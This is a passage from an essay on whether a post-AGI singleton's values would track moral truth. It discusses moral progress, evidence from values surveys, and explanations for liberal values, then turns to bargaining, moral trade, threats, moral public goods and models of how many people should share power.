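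Equality may have followed a similar course. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) cites anthropologists who have found that nomadic foragers don't let one grown man give orders to another, and that they share the meat of large animals with the whole band. If our ancestors lived this way, people were fairly egalitarian until farming made hierarchies possible, and the recent trend towards equality is partly a return to older values. The return is only partial because many foragers fought their neighbours constantly. In the foraging and other small-scale societies that Cofnas mentions, war caused between 8 and 59 per cent of men's deaths.

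A realist can say that the first farming societies lost a moral truth because their rulers benefited from denying it. That is quite possible, but it means that a society can lose a moral truth for several thousand years when its rulers have no use for it.

Values can also become more liberal without converging. Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, replies to Huemer that we have seen change, but that it isn't obvious people disagree less now than they did thousands of years ago. If every country becomes more liberal but the most liberal ones change fastest, their values will end up further apart.

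The best evidence on this comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about their values since 1981. Its cultural map (2023) places countries along two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which give religion a large role, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and wanting a say in decisions.

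Richer countries tend to be more secular and to put more weight on self-expression, but a country's values also depend on its history. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker, found in surveys of 65 societies that economic development was associated with large changes in values, but that distinctive traditions persisted. A historically Protestant country and a historically Orthodox one could both become richer and more tolerant and still differ in much the same ways as before. Inglehart and Welzel conclude in *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions* that people who expected development to transform cultures were right, as were those who expected cultures to endure.

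More recent work is worse for Huemer. Forethought cites *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds of the survey, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely these averages were spread. The spread grew over time on 27 of the questions, including by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

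Countries moved apart in more than one way:

| | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who think obedience is an important quality in a child | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who think so | 32% | 49% |
| Average acceptance of homosexuality in Canada, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average acceptance of homosexuality in Hong Kong, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide trend. But Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, and the gap between them grew because Canada changed faster. Huemer could say that both are moving toward the same values. He expects convergence to take centuries or even millennia, so forty years of divergence don't refute his view.

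The survey also leaves out the issues people agree on most. It has no questions about whether people may own slaves or burn witches, presumably because nearly everyone would give the same answer. The results depend on the choice of questions, and Forethought, which says it has not vetted the paper, notes that it is hard to decide which values to measure and how much weight to give each. Divergence also seems to have slowed. Among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, differences grew between the first two decades but not clearly between the last two.

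Still, the countries that changed most on these questions were mainly in Europe, Oceania and the Americas. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average opinion hardly became more liberal in Asia and Africa, where most of the world's people live.

Huemer's political evidence is also dated. He wrote that democracy appeared poised to take over the globe. In 2024 V-Dem, a research institute that classifies political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies were the majority. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state that year, more than in any other year since 1946. A bad decade or two can interrupt a real trend of several centuries, but these figures make it harder to argue that the trend is still accelerating.

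So a weaker form of Huemer's first premise is true. Governments almost everywhere now condemn slavery, torture and wars of conquest, at least officially, and this is a remarkable change. There is much less agreement about sex, the family and obedience.

### A single wave of influence

Even this limited agreement needs an explanation, and Forethought suggests three that don't involve moral truth. One is path dependence, meaning that liberalism was a single big wave of change and a different wave could easily have happened instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian.

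Huemer objects that it would be a coincidence if slavery, torture, segregation and the exclusion of women all lost support for unrelated reasons. But the reasons were often related, because one movement inspired another. Cofnas describes how an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution of 1780, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, revolutionaries issued a declaration of the rights of man in 1789, and two years later Olympe de Gouges answered it with a declaration of the rights of woman. Countries influenced one another too, so the abolition of slavery in fifty countries isn't fifty independent pieces of evidence.

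The realist can ask why these ideas spread so easily. Perhaps Bett's argument succeeded because there was no good reason to give freedom to white colonists and deny it to her. Liberal ideas have also survived after the powers that spread them left. Indian nationalists used liberal arguments against Britain, and India kept holding elections after independence. If liberalism had depended only on Western power, former subjects would have had good reason to drop it when foreign rule ended.

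This is a fair point against the idea that liberalism spread only by force, but an idea can have wide appeal without being true. Christianity and Islam can't both be entirely true, yet both have kept hundreds of millions of followers in countries whose original conquerors are long gone.

If the spread of liberal values was an accident, a singleton's values would depend on when it formed and who founded it. A singleton founded by today's liberal democracies might stay liberal for a very long time, but one founded by a victorious Third Reich might never have become liberal, because nothing would have drawn it towards those values.

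### Economic conditions

Another possibility is that modern economies reward liberal values. The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way people get their energy largely determines which values succeed. In his account, foragers owned little and moved around, so hierarchy was hard to maintain. Farming societies needed people to organise labour and defend land, and those that accepted kings, lords and male authority tended to do better. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated, mobile workers and large markets, so they favour political and gender equality and tolerate little violence.

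Morris's theory answers Huemer's complaint about coincidences, because one change in the economy could affect many values at once. It also accounts for the egalitarian foragers, who are hard to explain with a theory of steady moral discovery, since the truth about equality presumably didn't change when people began to farm.

Hanson thinks wealth explains the data much better than moral learning does. At any given time, richer countries hold more of a certain cluster of values, and countries acquire more of them as they grow richer. When a country's wealth jumps, its adoption of these values jumps too. If people were learning moral truths, he argues, they would learn mostly from one another, and poor countries would learn these truths at about the same time as rich ones.

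He adds that rational learners shouldn't change their minds in a predictable direction. Someone who expects next year's arguments to make them more opposed to slavery should already be more opposed to it now. Opinions have moved steadily in one direction for a long time, so Hanson doubts that learning explains the movement. This objection is weaker than the one about wealth, because Huemer doesn't think that people are ideal reasoners. A biology teacher can predict that many of her pupils will come to accept evolution, even though the pupils can't.

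Wealth can't be the whole explanation either. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, but their attitudes to homosexuality remained far apart. In the 76-country analysis, richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but there was no clear relationship in Asia or Africa. Huemer also objects that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries without becoming liberals. Hanson replies that many things vary differently between societies than within them. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich people within a society have about as many as their poorer neighbours.

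The best realist reply is that wealth changes values without discrediting them. Rich countries also know more astronomy, because they can afford telescopes and universities, but nobody concludes that astronomy is just a by-product of wealth. Perhaps people who are safe, educated and well fed are better placed to notice that foreigners and servants matter as much as they do.

The analogy would be more convincing if moral results could be checked the way an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse can. But the two explanations predict different things about a singleton. Forethought points out that human work may have no economic value after AGI arrives. If liberal values prevailed because modern economies needed educated and willing workers, rulers who no longer needed such workers would have little reason to remain liberal. If wealth instead helped people see moral truths, a far richer singleton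 should be at least as liberal as today's rich countries, provided its people shared in the wealth and were free to think.

### Pressure to conform

Forethought's remaining explanation is that globalisation rewards countries for adopting similar values, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two centuries ago. Some countries also change their laws to please others. Turkey abolished the death penalty in 2004 while it was trying to join the European Union, which doesn't admit countries that execute people.

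According to Cofnas, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster thinks that people who take part in a global culture will tend to adopt its values, and that this culture is liberal at present partly by accident. But countries' values moved apart in the decades after 1981, even though trade and travel grew enormously, which suggests that global pressure is not very strong. Values did become more similar among neighbouring countries, so the pressure may work mainly within regions. It may also affect what governments say in public much more than what people tell a survey.

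A realist can reply that conformity explains why latecomers adopted liberal values but not why the first adopters did. In 1750 a respectable European government could be expected to protect the slave trade, so the early abolitionists were refusing to conform. Britain later lost lives and spent money suppressing other countries' slave trading, when it could have conformed by leaving them alone. Something other than conformity must have persuaded the pioneers, though it need not have been the moral truth of their views.

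A singleton would have no other governments to impress. Any remaining pressure would come from its own rulers or from people's neighbours and employers, and it could promote any values equally well. If this explanation is right, we should expect a singleton's people to agree with one another, but we have no idea which values they would share.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas offers an explanation for the trend's liberal direction. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed and ordered about, so when a majority gains some power, it tends to demand protection from such treatment. When one group succeeds, others demand the same. As life becomes more peaceful, people become more sensitive to violence and find it easier to sympathise with strangers. For example, the public once turned out to watch criminals burn but later came to object even to public hangings.

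On this account, many people in violent societies kept fighting because they had no safe way to stop, not because they thought violence was good. Cofnas quotes a Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon who said his side was tired of killing but couldn't trust the others. Better policing can also reduce violence without a change in values. The American murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, though Americans already thought murder was unacceptable.

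This account seems to me better than Huemer's because it explains both the direction of the trend and its slow, uneven pace.

One good reply for a realist is that self-interest may lead societies towards moral truth. If Peter Railton is right that a just arrangement counts everyone's interests equally, then groups that successfully defend their interests push society towards justice, whatever their motives. Cofnas's explanation would then be a problem only for realists like Huemer, who think people grasp moral truths by something like mathematical insight.

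The other reply is that empathy may be a way of perceiving moral truth. Cofnas answers, much as Street does about moral beliefs in general, that empathy evolved because it helped animals care for their young and cooperate with partners who would return the favour. It would have helped them even if suffering had no moral importance, so a realist who relies on empathy needs some other reason to think it is accurate.

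People who reject Huemer's explanation can still believe in moral progress. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that cultural evolution, unlike moral realism, can explain how societies improve.

All of these explanations probably contain some truth, and so may Huemer's. But even his account gives little assurance about a singleton, because it depends on reformers who can find an audience. Locke wrote his letter on toleration in exile in the Netherlands, where English agents were looking for him, and under a singleton he would have had no other country to flee to.

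### Judging progress by the values it produced

Treating history as a record of moral discovery has a more basic problem. We judge the past by modern values, which history itself produced. People will therefore see history as leading towards whatever values they end up with.

Forethought quotes Douglas Hofstadter's description of a group of friends watching the sun set over the sea. Each of them sees a line of orange glints on the water that points straight at him, and may feel lucky to be standing in the right spot. A singleton's historians could make the same mistake. If the singleton valued obedience above everything, its historians could write a long and accurate history of how people gradually overcame the errors of individualism.

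Even by modern standards, progress is easy to exaggerate, because people notice the improvements and take the losses for granted. Forethought considers how history might look to a utilitarian. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States might now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. On this view, the trend towards small families has been an enormous loss. The growth of prisons and factory farming would also count against the modern world.

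Huemer's partial answer is that liberal values oppose the biases we would expect evolution and tradition to give people towards their own children, tribe and religion. This gives us some reason, independent of our already holding liberal values, to trust them. He adds that these values fit together into a coherent outlook, unlike an arbitrary list of opinions.

The point about bias is stronger than the point about coherence, since a warrior's code of honour can also be coherent. But a belief isn't true just because it goes against our inclinations. Some ascetics have taught that all pleasure is bad, which goes against our evolved desires far more than liberalism does.

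### Those who can't speak for themselves

Even if past progress was real and its causes continue to operate, they might not be enough to solve the moral problems that remain. Forethought points out that people overcame much discrimination and cruelty because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements, none of which farm animals can do.

Digital minds designed to enjoy serving people wouldn't complain either, even if their servitude was wrong. And people who will never exist can't object to not being created, though on some moral views it is a great loss if happy people never live.

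The realist can point out that concern for animals has grown in many countries even though animals cannot campaign for it and have no leverage over people. The European Union, for example, banned the barren battery cage for laying hens in 2012. This is a problem for the view that moral change always follows the self-interest of the groups that benefit. It is less of a problem for Cofnas, because a hen in a tiny cage looks miserable and people feel sorry for her. While concern for animals grew, the number of animals in factory farms also rose enormously.

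A contented digital servant would not arouse that kind of pity. If a singleton's people came to see that its treatment was wrong, they would have to do so through argument, without protest or sympathy to prompt them. There are a few modest precedents for this. Few people feel much for lobsters, but in 2022, after a government-commissioned review of the scientific evidence, Britain passed a law recognising lobsters, crabs and octopuses as sentient, though it did not ban boiling them alive.

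## Shared values as the result of a bargain

If enough groups in a singleton made deals with each other, its people might all support the same laws and pursue the same goals without anyone having discovered a moral truth or defeated an opponent. For example, most people hardly mind how a lobster dies, so the few who mind a lot could offer the rest something in return for a kinder method, rather than having to convince them that boiling lobsters alive is wrong.

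Whether a bargain would amount to shared values depends on whether the parties come to think its terms are right or only put up with them because they couldn't get better ones.

### Treaties and toleration

The political philosopher John Rawls built a theory of democratic stability on this difference. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he calls an agreement that people merely put up with a "modus vivendi". His typical example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. If the treaty is well negotiated, neither state can gain by breaking it, so both keep it. But each is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

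In an overlapping consensus, people with conflicting religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. For example, some believers may support freedom of conscience because their religion teaches that faith must be free. Followers of Kant or Mill may support it because they value autonomy or individuality. Others may have no wider theory and think that such political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

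Rawls tests which kind of agreement a society has by asking what would happen if power shifted. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped if it had become dominant. Something similar happened in France, where Henry IV ended decades of religious war in 1598 with the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in many places and keep garrisons in fortified towns. By 1629 his son's armies had broken the Protestants' military power, and in 1685 his grandson Louis XIV revoked the edict.

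Suppose three great powers founded a singleton, each took a third of the votes, and machines enforced those shares forever. Power would never shift between them, so nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they supported the arrangement or only endured it.

A modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus. Rawls points out that most people's beliefs are only loosely connected, so they can live with toleration for years without asking whether it fits their religion. They see that toleration keeps the peace, and they learn to trust neighbours who tolerate them in return. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religion rather than give up toleration. Rawls remarks that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms.

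The resulting agreement is sincere, but it is weak evidence of moral truth if Catholics, Kantians and atheists all adjusted their beliefs to fit the same institutions. This doesn't trouble Rawls, because he wants principles that people who disagree about truth can live under together, and he isn't trying to prove those principles true.

Rawls would have been suspicious of a singleton whose people shared all their final values. He thought that people in free societies will always disagree about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only the oppressive use of state power could maintain agreement on a single answer. The citizens in his overlapping consensus share the important aim of having just institutions but disagree about much else. He also accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil wars, open or latent.

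A believer in moral convergence could reply that Rawls had only about three centuries of democratic thought to draw on, which is very little time for free people to settle the hardest questions. Rulers who could design their subjects might also get agreement without oppressing anyone in the usual sense. Still, his claim fits every large society so far fairly well.

### What each side can fall back on

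The terms of a bargain depend on what each party would get without one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the standard account of how. He considers two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and sets out conditions that their bargain should meet. There must be no other available deal that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. If they lose some options they wouldn't have chosen, their choice must stay the same. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains, where a gain is what someone gets from the deal minus what they would have had without it.

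Suppose two powers, North and South, are dividing 100 units of resources, and each values every unit equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, they take 50 each, because that split gives the largest product of their gains (50 × 50 = 2,500). Now suppose North could get 60 units without a deal, while South would still get nothing. If North's share is *x*, the product of their gains is (*x* − 60)(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 80. North therefore gets the 60 units it could have had without a deal plus half of the remaining 40, and South gets the other 20.

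If North and South then founded a singleton and funded their values in these proportions, North's values would get four times as much funding as South's. The calculation would be the same whether North had better values or merely a bigger army.

This also happens under rules other than Nash's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* compares three influential rules using R. B. Braithwaite's example of two musicians, Luke and Matthew, living within earshot of each other. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, but Matthew prefers that to silence. If they fail to agree and both play, Luke suffers more, so Matthew can hold out for more of the playing time. All three rules leave Matthew better off than Luke.

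Rawls thought that justice could not work this way. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which he rejects "threat advantage", de facto political power and wealth as bases for political justice. A fair agreement, in his view, must first remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history. He therefore imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, so that Matthew wouldn't know whether he was Matthew or Luke. The founders of a real singleton would know both their identities and their military strength.

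Some philosophers think that morality is a kind of bargain. According to David Gauthier, moral principles are the terms that rational people would agree to for their mutual advantage. If he is right, a singleton's values could be correct because they were the outcome of a bargain. But Gauthier excluded advantages that one party had gained by making the other worse off, so if North had stolen its 60 units from South, the bargain would have to start from the position before the theft. On his theory, too, the correct terms can differ from those that the stronger party could get.

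Bargaining can also produce a taste for equality. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled a population whose members meet in pairs and claim a third, a half or two-thirds of a prize. If two claims add up to more than the whole prize, both people get nothing. Strategies that do well become more common. From most starting points, everyone ends up claiming half, because people who claim a third get too little and people who claim two-thirds often get nothing. A singleton's people might therefore believe in equal shares because their ancestors did well by claiming them. But everyone in Skyrms's model has the same fallback, so the model gives little reason to expect equal splits between parties as unequal as an empire and a village.

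Founders who agreed on the weight of each side's values would still have to deal with disagreements about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a paper on designing one agent to serve two parties, shows that a fixed weighting of their goals isn't the best deal when they hold different beliefs. Suppose North and South start with equal weight, and North gives a new kind of reactor an 80 per cent chance of working while South gives it 20 per cent. Each expects to be proved right, so both would prefer a deal that shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. If the reactor works, the weights become 80 to 20. North's values would then prevail because North was right about engineering, which has no obvious connection with being right about ethics.

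### Moral trade

So far the two powers have wanted the same units for themselves. Two parties who want different things can often both do much better than they would under an even split. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a vegetarian, Victoria, who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

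People with directly opposed views can trade too. One of Ord's characters plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so the two colleagues both give the money to Oxfam instead.

Paul now behaves as though he cares about chickens, but he doesn't. An observer who inferred a singleton's values from its laws and diets could mistake many such trades for moral agreement. But the agreement might become real over time. Ord mentions Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what justice requires, even if they start for the wrong reasons. After ten years without meat, Paul might feel sorry for chickens. Like the citizens in Rawls's account, he would then sincerely hold a value he had first accepted as part of a deal.

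Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon in secret, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Paul himself may not know. Some people might even take up eating meat in the hope that someone would pay them to stop.

A moral trade improves the world according to the people who make it, but it may look terrible to everyone else. If moral realism is true, it could also make the world objectively worse. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen systematically, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. If those views were so misguided that acting on them usually did harm, moral trade would not be our main problem. This is a fair defence of moral trade, but Ord assumes the connection between our values and moral truth that Street's Darwinian dilemma calls into question.

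Forethought considers trade more promising than WAM-convergence, in which most people with power discover what is good and pursue it. With trade, it might be enough for a small minority to do so, provided the minority's values are "resource-compatible" with other people's. Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost completely. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Or if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

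Trade achieves much less between people with linear preferences, who always think that twice the resources would be twice as good and so never have galaxies to spare. If two such people own a galaxy each, even a perfect trade can only double what each achieves, because at best both galaxies would serve each person as well as their own did before. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred owners and a use of their galaxies that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

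People with similar values may find it harder to trade than people with different values. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, could probably strike a better deal with either of them.

Forethought expects that the same bargaining rule could give very different results at different times. People who are still fairly poor might accept a comfortable life on Earth and let others have the distant galaxies. Once everyone is extremely rich, they already have the comfortable life, and their remaining wants may be ones that no amount of resources can satisfy. The results also depend on how decisions are made. A singleton that decided everything by majority vote might ban something that most people disliked slightly and a few valued above everything else,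 and the few could not then buy it at any price.

### Threats

In Nash's 1950 model, neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. This leaves out threats, in which one party tries to get better terms by making the other's fallback worse.

Suppose North and South are dividing 100 units, and each would get 30 without a deal. Nash's rule splits the gains from a deal equally, so each gets 50. North now builds weapons and commits itself to using them if the talks fail. A war would leave North with 20 units and damage South so badly that South would value the outcome at −40. Under the same rule, each side now gets 60 more than it would have after a war, so North gets 80 and South gets 20. North gains this without fighting, and South ends up with less than the 30 units it would have had if the two had left each other alone.

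Nash extended his bargaining theory to threats in 1953. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which reviews that extension, shows that a bargain based on threats can be worse than an outcome the parties could have reached by acting separately.

People with moral convictions can be threatened through the things they care about. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses resources he would have put to good use, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

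People with the correct moral view might be less willing than others to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried a threat out. Carrying out threats would be worse still, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. A future that spent only a small part of its resources on executed threats could then lose most of its value. Forethought says that it hasn't looked deeply into the subject and that there is little public writing on it, partly because people worry that discussing threats might encourage them.

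A singleton could presumably suppress threats, since it could stop anyone from building the weapons needed to make them. But its founders would have to agree to this, and those best at making threats would have the least reason to agree. Forethought doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade might still achieve a great deal among selfish people with linear preferences if they all shared one minor preference. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each of whom is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, so a noble values giving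 one away a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants gain a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as the coin he loses. Every noble may therefore refuse to give to charity but vote for the tax.

Christiano calls poverty relief in this kingdom a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies the idea to a very rich future civilisation. People there can buy three things. "Basics" are things like food and shelter, and people soon have enough of them. "Self-sims" are simulations of oneself, which stand for anything that only the buyer values. "Consensium" is whatever everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each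 person's satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on basics, *y* is what the person spends on self-sims, and *g* is what the whole world spends on consensium. The world has $100 trillion to spend, and everything costs a dollar a unit.

A single ruler who owned everything would spend her first $400 on basics. At that point, another dollar of basics would add only 0.025 to her satisfaction, and self-sims would become a better buy. She would never buy consensium, because a dollar of it would add only 0.000000000005.

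If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and can't coordinate, they all reason as she does. Each spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on self-sims.

The result changes if they can agree to tax themselves. A tax of a dollar each raises $10 billion for consensium, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person's satisfaction. That is twice what each of them would get from a dollar of self-sims. They therefore stop buying self-sims and cut their spending on basics to $100 each, because beyond that another dollar of basics adds less than 0.05.

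| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

By their own standards, the people who coordinate do much better. Each person's satisfaction is 505, compared with 260 if they all buy self-sims.

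Each person values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²), so a tax of a dollar each is worth paying only if at least 5 billion people pay it. With 4 billion taxpayers, the tax would add 0.02 to each person's satisfaction, less than the 0.025 they would get from self-sims, and they would spend nothing on consensium. With 6 billion, it would add 0.03, and they would spend about 98 per cent of their wealth on consensium. The figure of 5 billion follows from numbers Forethought chose for illustration. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible for real people, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

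People in the coordinated world would be just as selfish as those in the uncoordinated world, even though 99 per cent of their world's wealth would go to one shared purpose. A singleton's spending can therefore be a very poor guide to what its people most want.

### Getting people to pay

Each person in the coordinated world would be even better off letting everyone else pay for consensium. Someone who spent all $10,000 on basics and self-sims while the others funded consensium would have a satisfaction of about 755 instead of 505. But if everyone tried this, nobody would fund consensium.

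Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts would solve the problem, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. It considered contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or confused person can block the deal. If 90 per cent is enough, each person may hope that the others will sign without them. Forethought calculated that if 1,000 people decide at the same time, and value consensium 1 per cent as much as self-sims, the chance of success is about 33 per cent. For 100 million people who value it 0.001 per cent as much, the chance is only 0.001 per cent, although each would get $900 worth of benefit for a dollar.

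Better technology could create new ways to cheat. Someone who expected such a contract might alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about consensium. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, so they would contribute nothing but still get the consensium they once cared about. If everyone did this, nobody would want the contract and it would not be made.

Forethought favours governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods those people vote for. A democratic singleton would fit this description well, because a singleton can by definition control taxation. But taxes also make people pay for things they don't value.

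The model works neatly partly because everyone in it has the same wealth and preferences. Nobody has a better fallback than anyone else, so nobody can hold out for better terms. If one country owned most of the wealth, its citizens might refuse a tax that cost them more than it cost others, or agree only if they could choose what counted as consensium.

The result also changes if people in the future spend a roughly fixed share of their income on good causes, however much good a dollar can do, as most people today seem to. Coordination would then make consensium cheaper, but people would not spend any more on it, and the number of people with power would make no difference.

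If people tire of the things that only they value, one ruler may fund shared goods better than many people who can't coordinate, because she has only one set of private wants to satisfy before she spends on shared goods. In some cases, she does better even than many people who can coordinate. Suppose everyone wants one unit of private goods and then cares only about the shared good, each unit of which they value 0.0005 times as much as the private unit. With 10,000 units in the world, a single ruler would spend 9,999 on the shared good. A thousand people who coordinated would spend only 9,000, since each would take a private unit first.

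A single ruler might also fund consensium if she thought, as some philosophers do, that she should cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe. She would value the consensium they created but not their self-sims. She couldn't free-ride on these agents, because her own selfishness would be evidence that they were selfish too. But many philosophers reject this way of making decisions.

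A good that everyone values isn't necessarily worthy. People might all care a little about punishing wrongdoers far too harshly, and a well-run tax would then fund a great deal of punishment. Groups might also prefer smaller deals to a global one. If people value their own nation's glory 100 times as much as consensium, each will do ten times better by joining a billion compatriots to pay for glory than 10 billion people to pay for consensium.

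Forethought sees some hope if moral realism is true, because many people might then value whatever is impartially best at least a little. But humans might agree to fill the universe with happy humans when other kinds of mind could flourish far more on the same resources. Their bargain would then reflect what humans have in common and miss much of what is good.

### How many people should share power

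If most people don't care how anyone uses the distant galaxies, a few people with the right values could do a great deal of good, provided some of them have power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this by sorting powerholders, the people with a real share in deciding how the future goes, into three types. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, which is the correct goal in the model. Rivals want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched cosmos. Easygoers want a good life in the Milky Way and don't much mind what happens elsewhere.

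An auction then divides up space. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, it has three-quarters.

Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals each occur once in 10,000 people. A single powerholder chosen at random would almost certainly be an easygoer, who would do nothing valuable with the distant galaxies. Adding powerholders raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. But once the group is large enough to contain several bodhisattvas and several rivals, further additions bring in both types equally often, so the bodhisattvas' expected share stays close to a half.

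Forethought also considers a fourth type, the destroyers, any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might, for instance, set off a physical process that wrecked the universe. This table gives the expected share of possible value without destroyers, and with destroyers who occur once in a million people:

| Powerholders | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
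| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because the others would probably see the danger and prevent it. If one person could, Forethought's guesses about how common destroyers are imply that adding powerholders helps only until there are about 10,000 of them.

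These results depend heavily on how common each type is, which nobody knows. Forethought's rough estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are far more common than bodhisattvas, sharing power more widely soon stops helping. With one rival in every 100 people and one bodhisattva in every 10,000, the expected share never exceeds about 1 per cent. Moral public goods matter more in that case, because they give the rivals a reason to spend money on something they all value a little. If each rival values the shared good a millionth as much as their own project, at least a million must take part for the deal to be worthwhile.

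Moral truth plays only a small part in the auction. The bodhisattvas get the same share as equally numerous rivals, however good their arguments are, because the auction allocates shares only by money. Truth can affect the result only by influencing how many powerholders become bodhisattvas before the auction.

Sharing power might help with that as well. A lone dictator may be surrounded by people who depend on her and are afraid to argue, while a hundred powerholders with different outlooks could challenge one another as equals. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 people. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone with a rare moral insight and the means to develop it, and Forethought expects this benefit to continue up to about 10,000 people.

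Taking all these effects together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those alive today, so the estimate gives little support to democracy. But it leaves out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. It also assumes that the correct moral view is linear, meaning that value rises in proportion to resources. Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is higher.

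In the models, powerholders also differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. Those who took power together would probably be much more alike, having belonged to the same party, army or company. If 10,000 such people were only as varied as 100 strangers, the expected share in the simple model would be about 1 per cent instead of 43 per cent.

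## Proposals for keeping a singleton open to correction

People who take power together often share blind spots, and there may be nobody outside the group to point them out. Several writers have therefore proposed ways for later generations, or machines, to correct the founders' values. Whoever ran the correction would hold a great deal of power in the meantime and might never give it up.

### The long reflection

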